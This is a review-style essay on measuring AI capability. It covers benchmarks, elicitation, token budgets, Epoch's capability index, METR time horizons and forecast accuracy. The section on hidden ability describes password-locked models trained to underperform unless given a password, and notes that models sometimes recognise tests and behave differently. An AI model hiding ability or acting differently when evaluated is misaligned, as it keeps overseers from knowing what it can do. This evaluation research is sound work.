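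Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on Epoch AI's capability index, but Fable averaged 82% on the tasks and Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

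The failure on every task partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. The tasks also come from a single research group, and better instructions or several attempts might have brought out more ability. But these limits do not explain the 17-point gap between two models that attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

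Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. The models in the October round did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. Developers can quickly improve models on whatever they can measure, so progress on benchmarks probably overstates progress on skills that are hard to score.

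### Consistency on easy questions

An ordinary score is an average over single attempts. For someone who wants to hand over a task completely, it matters more how reliably the model succeeds on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and the Google team put every question to 18 models six times.

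The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then used the six answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. That chance averaged 86% for the top five.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have answered about 70% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. The actual figure was 92%, because it answered most questions correctly every time and failed a few almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Users can reduce the second kind of error, but not the first, by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

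Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these mistakes than with questions about text.

Like Humanity's Last Exam, this benchmark contains only questions that at least one model failed during its construction, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual human testers answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people were consistent over repeated attempts. Their results are good evidence that the best models have blind spots on simple questions, but not that people are more reliable.

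The two models that nearly tied on Epoch AI's index come out in opposite orders on the two tests.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tasks, average | 82% | 65% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 answers correct | 73.7% | 92.4% |

A company choosing a research assistant would have good reason to prefer Fable, while one that needed to read thousands of photographs would probably prefer Astra. Neither could have learned this from the index. Likewise, a developer that relies on one overall score can't tell which tasks a new model does well.

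### What is lost when a harder test replaces an old one

Scaling optimists can point out that researchers keep replacing saturated benchmarks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of expert work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scored only 12%. As long as someone keeps writing tests like this, there will usually be one that separates the best models, so developers can still measure capability when any single benchmark saturates.

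This is a good reply to the claim that measurement has broken down, but the replacement benchmarks can saturate quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Akhtar and colleagues had named ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series, as one of the expert-designed benchmarks that had resisted saturation.

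Each replacement also interrupts the record. Nobody can say whether going from 86% to 90% on MMLU was a larger improvement than going from 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam, because the two scales have no common unit. Researchers can link an old test to a new one if enough models have taken both, but companies withdraw old models. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for their exam, but Google retired the model before they could run it on the finished version. Even revising a test can make scores hard to compare, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Its creators have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 68% on it is not directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original.

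A new test may also cover different abilities. GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance because its makers expect most early AI revenue to come from other fields. A developer that switched to it from a broader benchmark would no longer see how its models were doing in those areas. Moving to harder questions can similarly hide failures on simple tasks, such as counting coffee mugs, which a test of research mathematics doesn't measure.

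Designers usually base a new benchmark's difficulty on what current models fail. Scores therefore start low, which can make models look weak just after they have mastered the previous test. A fixed human standard would avoid this, but it becomes harder to maintain as the questions get more difficult. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, needed nearly 1,000 experts to write its questions. Epoch AI keeps such a standard by having people grade each piece of work, which is too slow to do on thousands of tasks for every new model.

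## What a failed test leaves open

On any benchmark, a low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model solves a problem it has not seen before, and did not guess, it has the ability to solve it. If it fails, the tester may have written an unclear prompt, withheld a tool the model needed, stopped it too early or let it try only once. Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that a model shows its full ability. When testers do it badly, they underestimate the model even if the benchmark is sound.

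### From prompts to agents

People who tried GPT-3 in 2020 soon noticed that a failed test might reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability. Gwern's *GPT 3* (2020), a long record of experiments with the model, states the rule as "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which a bored or hostile child can easily fail but can hardly ace by accident. Another early user ran four slightly different prompts five times each and concluded in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* that a failure proved only that the prompt had not worked.

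For example, Gwern reports that better prompting could raise GPT-3's score on the Word in Context benchmark above 70%, where guessing would get 50%. The prompt was therefore at least part of the obstacle, although PaLM's success on the benchmark had suggested that GPT-3 was too small.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, writing as nost in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), explained why a prompted model can perform below its ability. A language model learns to predict what a writer would put next, and writers make mistakes. If a prompt reads like the work of someone bad at arithmetic, a wrong sum may be the best prediction. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, removes this ambiguity. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned Google model about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's size, did about as well as a prompted GPT-3 on most of the tasks in OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper.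 BERT had usually been given more examples, but nostalgebraist concluded that either prompting had failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability or its extra size had added very little.

Prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Larger models are better at guessing what a tester wants, so some of their apparent improvement may come from understanding the question better.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it already had the ability when it got the lower scores.

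Developers then turned models into agents by adding a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. Scores now depended on the scaffold as well as the prompt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its published estimates of how long a task models can complete as reasonable lower bounds.

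A strong model can write the scaffold for a weak one. In the 72 runs described in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), these scaffolds brought weaker models closer to the performance of much stronger ones on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The benefit shrank as the weaker model improved, because there were fewer errors left to correct.

### Elicitation measured as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. They defined the compute-equivalent gain as

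gain = C′/C

where C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute a developer would need to train an equally good model without the improvement.

For example, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. On those tests, the tools helped as much as increasing the smaller model's training compute more than 20-fold would have. Teaching the model to use them took only about 0.1% of its original training compute.

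Most of the techniques the team reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks. On one mathematics test, generating 100 solutions and using a trained checker to pick the best was worth more than a 26-fold increase, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. At the rate training compute has been growing, it increases 20-fold in about two years.

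These gains are often narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction following as much as increasing its training compute more than 3,900 times would have, but it didn't help on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Companies have since trained reasoning and tool use into their models, so testers can't expect the same techniques to add as much again.

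### Larger budgets

Current models' test scores depend heavily on how many tokens the tester lets them use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, based mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let the models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit for the best one. The table compares the models' scores at the usual token budget and at a larger one.

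| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

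The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. The two smallest gains were on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference, which is good evidence that extra tokens alone don't help there. The SWE-Bench Pro result is weaker evidence, because the budget was already large and did not quite double.

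The effect is much bigger on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks, here meaning the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

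A fixed token limit can also make progress look too slow, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget among several attempts. Testers of recent models are therefore more likely to miss abilities by stopping a long attempt early than by allowing too few attempts.

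Testers can try to predict how a model would perform with a larger token budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes evaluations in which the overall success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget. If a model scores 30% with a million tokens and 40% with ten million, extending the line gives 50% with a hundred million. But each task tends to become solvable within a fairly narrow range of budgets, so the straight line depends on the mix of tasks and could bend if the remaining ones are much harder.

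Larger token budgets also stop helping eventually. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. To match a model with ten times the training compute, a user needed about 25 times as much compute when running the smaller model. Models with more training compute still scored higher at any given budget.

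### Rare successes

Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 1% of its attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, because 0.99 to the power 20 is 0.82. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the success rate on a single attempt. With 500 attempts, the same model has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

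| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 5% |

Repeated failure does set an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate were 14%, 20 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident the rate is lower than that. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the tester needs 299 failures in a row. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. This limit applies only to the prompt, tools and budget the tester used.

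A rare success is most useful to someone who can recognise it. A programmer can run each attempt and keep the one that works, but a patient who receives 500 diagnoses can't tell which is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and only 9 when they didn't.

Testers can't always run hundreds of attempts at every problem, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller samples. The average success rate is not enough for this. For example, two sets of problems could both have an average rate of 1%. In the uniform set, every problem has a rate of 1%, while in the varied set, many problems are well below 1% and a few are well above it.

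After 20 attempts, 18% of problems are solved in the uniform set and 17% in the varied set, assuming one common pattern of variation. After 500 attempts, the figures are 99% and 83%.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how success rates vary from problem to problem. They allocate most attempts to the hardest problems, fit a curve to the spread of success rates, and average the formula above over that curve. Using about 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted how many problems a model would solve in up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were more accurate than those of older methods, one of which sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. They checked against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, so they couldn't verify success rates below about one in 10,000.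 Their method also assumes that the model doesn't learn from its earlier attempts.

A related method forecasts rare harmful behaviour across many prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt in a small sample is to produce the behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise predictably as the sample grows, so they can extend the trend to many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as warnings but imprecise, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The method also assumes that later users will write the same kinds of prompts, but people who want to misuse a model may change their approach.

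### How tightly testers can limit hidden ability

In a 2023 interview in *Intelligence Testing*, the interviewer asked two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Schiefer, how confident they would be that an ability was absent if a team had worked hard to elicit it and failed. Bowman answered, "Not very." They also said that the people who know best how to elicit a company's models usually work for that company, but an auditor should be independent of it.

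Scaling optimists can reply that fine-tuning is a much stronger test than prompting. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) checked this by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while MMLU took a few hundred. When the team had no good examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked.

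This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can reveal an ability that people know how to demonstrate, but weaker evidence that it can reveal abilities beyond those of human experts, for which nobody can supply good examples. When the examples were often wrong, part of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many the team used. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model could do before, because, as Bowman points out, a model trained on a huge number of examples may just repeat them.

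Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low score may not show what they would do elsewhere. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, even when the tester has allowed plenty of attempts.

The limits are fairly tight where people can supply good examples, testers can run many attempts, and scores have stopped rising with the budget, but they are loose for long tasks. On AISI's set of 71 short hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still rising at the maximum budget of 50 million tokens. The sevenfold difference between AISI's two estimates of time horizon suggests how much a conventional test can underestimate a model's ability. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" for decisions that depend on an ability being absent, with protective measures starting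 below the capability level considered dangerous.

Wide use reveals much of what testers miss. If users make 100 million requests that could bring out an ability, and it appears once in a million, it will appear about 100 times. But someone has to notice and report it, and a person who finds a harmful use may keep quiet. Users also rarely devote 50 million tokens to one task. These discoveries come only after release, so they don't cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

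## Common scales and steady trends

Scaling optimists accept that single tests are unreliable, so they look at many together. Benchmarks saturate, contain errors and miss abilities, but if these faults are unrelated, they should largely cancel out. For example, if a model's scores on 40 benchmarks are each off by about 10 points, some too high and others too low, their average will typically be off by only about 1.6 points.

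### The optimists' case

Gwern, whose experiments with GPT-3 showed how much its performance depends on the prompt, named the position in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern argued that larger networks would keep gaining abilities like this because acquiring them is the easiest way to reduce error on sufficiently varied text. If so, later models will usually be able to do what today's can't.

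In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Companies have been multiplying their resources at a fairly constant rate, so intelligence should rise in a straight line over time. Altman also observed that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, which implies that steady progress can have dramatic effects.

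Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024) to forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027. He estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were worth another threefold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. Tools and better post-training would add more. In his view, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and a second jump of that size could produce AGI. He said that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

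Gwern's argument implies that abilities will arrive, but not which ones or when. Altman and Aschenbrenner make stronger claims, which can't be tested without a scale of intelligence. School ages are a poor scale because GPT-4 knew more law than any high-school student but still made mistakes that a child would not. Researchers have since built two better scales.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

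A benchmark that is too hard is as uninformative as a saturated one because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Models now go from scoring near 0% on a benchmark to saturating it so quickly that no single benchmark covers a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

The method assumes that each model has one ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, links them:

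expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point. The table gives expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.15.

| Model's ability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 150) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 165) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 18% | 2% |
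| 150 | 50% | 10% |
| 160 | 82% | 32% |
| 170 | 95% | 68% |
| 180 | 99% | 90% |

The model's ability rises by 10 points at every step. Someone who followed only the easier benchmark would think that progress had almost stopped after 160, even though most of the improvement on the harder benchmark comes after that point.

Researchers know only the scores, so they use a fitting program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests. Epoch AI sets its scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of zero would not mean that a model had no ability, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

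The index's scores are uncertain because it has only about 50 benchmarks, and most models have been tested on fewer than half of them. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These scores are too close to show which model is better, but both are clearly far ahead of the original GPT-4, which scores 126.2.

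### A straight line with a bend in it

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Among models without this training, it rose by about 6 points a year.

The recent line fits very well. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about 2 points of it, or roughly eight weeks of progress. Ten of the thirteen came from OpenAI, so the line mostly describes one company's releases.

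A forecast from the earlier line would have been far too low. Extended to June 2026, the line reaches about 144, and Claude Fable 5 scored more than 18 points above that. No one could have told from the trend among older models that a new training method was about to change it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether such a bend is real or noise. The researchers took four measures of progress and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to data from the earlier models, used it to predict the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. This method favours curves that forecast well over those that only fit past data.

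Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts for these measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't establish whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. These curves would give very different forecasts for 2028.

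The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have had little reason to train for this set-up. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

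Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, so later models are a proper test of it. The line predicts a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. This score is just inside the interval, but it is about five months ahead of the line and nearly three times as far from it as any earlier record-setter's. Claude Fable 5.2 could be an unusually good model or the start of another bend in the trend.

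Trends inside individual companies are less uniform. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate from METR's assessment inside the company and adds that METR was unsure of the cause. Google DeepMind, by contrast, told Decrypt in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A developer can therefore be speeding up while the public frontier advances steadily, especially if its best models are not yet public.

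### Time horizons

METR's time horizons use a unit that people can picture, the time a task takes a human expert. AISI's horizons for hacking were the task lengths that models completed 80% of the time, while METR's main figure uses 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

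chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and s is the slope. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.4 and the chance of success is about 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 20%. The chance reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes or less.

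This is why Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon for deciding how much work to hand over without review. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

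The people METR times are also new to each task. An employee who already knows a project can often do the same work much faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new hire's time. Most jobs lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

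### When the tasks ran out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest, so task lengths were least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models.

With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The trend since 2023 also became steeper, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

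Claude Opus 4.6 soon came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least once. It always failed only five, which left little evidence of where its success rate would fall below half. In May METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new model's result was at the ceiling of the test, so the method could not measure how much better it was.

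Errors in METR's estimates of human task times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If the estimates were twice the true times for every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time it takes horizons to double would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

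One possible error would also affect the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easier tasks. Recent models' horizons depend on the hard tasks, so these models would look weaker than they are, and the real trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

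### Week-long tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a larger revision in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models' capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

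METR also gave models work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples relevant to automating AI research. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Many people would probably fail to produce a design that METR's own researchers would want to use, so the standard is high. Still, the contrast with week-long programming tasks is large. Task length can't explain it, because a person can grade an argument in far less than a week. Design and argument-grading tasks lack an automatic check, which makes them hard to use in reinforcement learning. Two tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a single time horizon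 would hide this.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the trend with records of real work. Naam estimated models' 80% time horizons from their ECI scores and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's method gives about 27 hours, while the companies' corresponding figures are roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

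These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they probably exaggerate the problem. Naam converted one scale into the other instead of using measured horizons, and an 80% success rate is demanding for real requests, some of which nobody could complete. In the earlier example, a model with a 4-hour horizon had an 80% horizon of about one hour. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would drop to about 15 minutes, even though the model would be just as capable.

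Impossible tasks could thus explain a fourfold gap, but not easily a 33-fold one. Results on real work look more encouraging at a 50% success rate. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Tasks of that length are still much shorter than a working week. Progress on METR's tasks is good evidence that models are also improving at real work, but it is a poor guide to how long a real task they can handle.

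### Whether a point or an hour means anything

Gregory Lewis makes a deeper objection to both loss and the capability index. To measure how fast AI is improving, or whether it is speeding up, researchers need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of capability everywhere. Temperature scales have equal units, since a rise of one degree is the same at 10 degrees as at 50. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so researchers can use the existing ones to put models roughly in order but not to determine how far apart they are.

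On the ECI, the size of a point depends on the assumed logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis also replaced each score with the model's rank, which discards the size of the gaps between models. The chart looked much the same, with a correlation of about 0.97 between scores and ranks. A smooth rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that its points are equal in size.

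Lewis also suspects that the benchmarks helped produce the acceleration of 2024. Test designers write questions that separate the models available at the time, and many of the benchmarks added from 2024 on tested the kind of reasoning that the new models were good at. These newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered a set of very short tasks and their gains began to come from longer ones. The trends on the two scales may have steepened together because the scales share a flaw, though Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

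Measuring progress in hours gives odd results, even though hours look like a more natural unit. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. If a minute always represented the same amount of capability, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would be bigger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this, but then progress looks like a straight line instead of an exponential curve. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles with each additional 6% or so of METR's tasks it solves, so the steep chart and the straight one contain nearly the same information.

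A likely reason is that the time people need grows exponentially as problems get harder for them. A student may need weeks for a problem that a mathematician solves in an hour, but few people would say that the mathematician is a hundred times as good at mathematics.

Lewis's argument is strong against claims that AI has become twice as capable or that its capability is growing exponentially. It also weakens the comparison between 6 and 14 points a year, because the older models are mostly lower on the scale, where a point may represent a different amount of capability.

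The argument is a weaker objection to forecasting. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so o1 still scores higher than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released more than two months later. A forecast of when a model will pass a given score can also be checked, whatever the score means. Forecasters can convert a predicted score back into a percentage on a familiar benchmark, which people can check without interpreting the points. But forecasters still have to choose a curve to extend, and changing the scale can bend a straight trend line.

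### How forecasts have turned out

Steady trends have sometimes predicted progress better than expectations of a leap. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been some reasonably compelling arguments that reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by then. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024, with no very large jumps. GPT-5's horizon was only two to four hours, depending on the set of tasks.

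Choosing which trend to extend is harder. At the start of 2026, the model with the longest measured time horizon was Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours. METR's figures supported three quite different forecasts for November 2026.

| Period used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
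| From 2024 | 89 days | 84 hours |

METR's November result of about 40 hours is closest to the middle forecast, although the tasks had changed by then. All three forecasters would have been extending a steady trend, but the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's other staff did no better in a rough poll, giving an average chance of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

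*METR time horizons now 10x year* instead predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year when the post was written. It predicts the slowdown because companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their spending. The November doubling time still corresponds to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

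The broadest check is *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd, which scores 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

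This result only partly supports the optimists. People who expected rapid growth to continue were closer to the truth than people who expected it to fade. But most forecasters, including experts who could see the trends, underestimated progress. If capability were easy to forecast, their errors would have been small and would have fallen on both sides. A developer that had planned its security around the typical forecast would have been late. Todd's results also cover a single period of fast progress, and the same optimism could prove wrong if progress slowed.

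### Forecasting an index and forecasting an ability

Todd's least accurate forecast was for a single test, FrontierMath. Although more bullish than most, Todd expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

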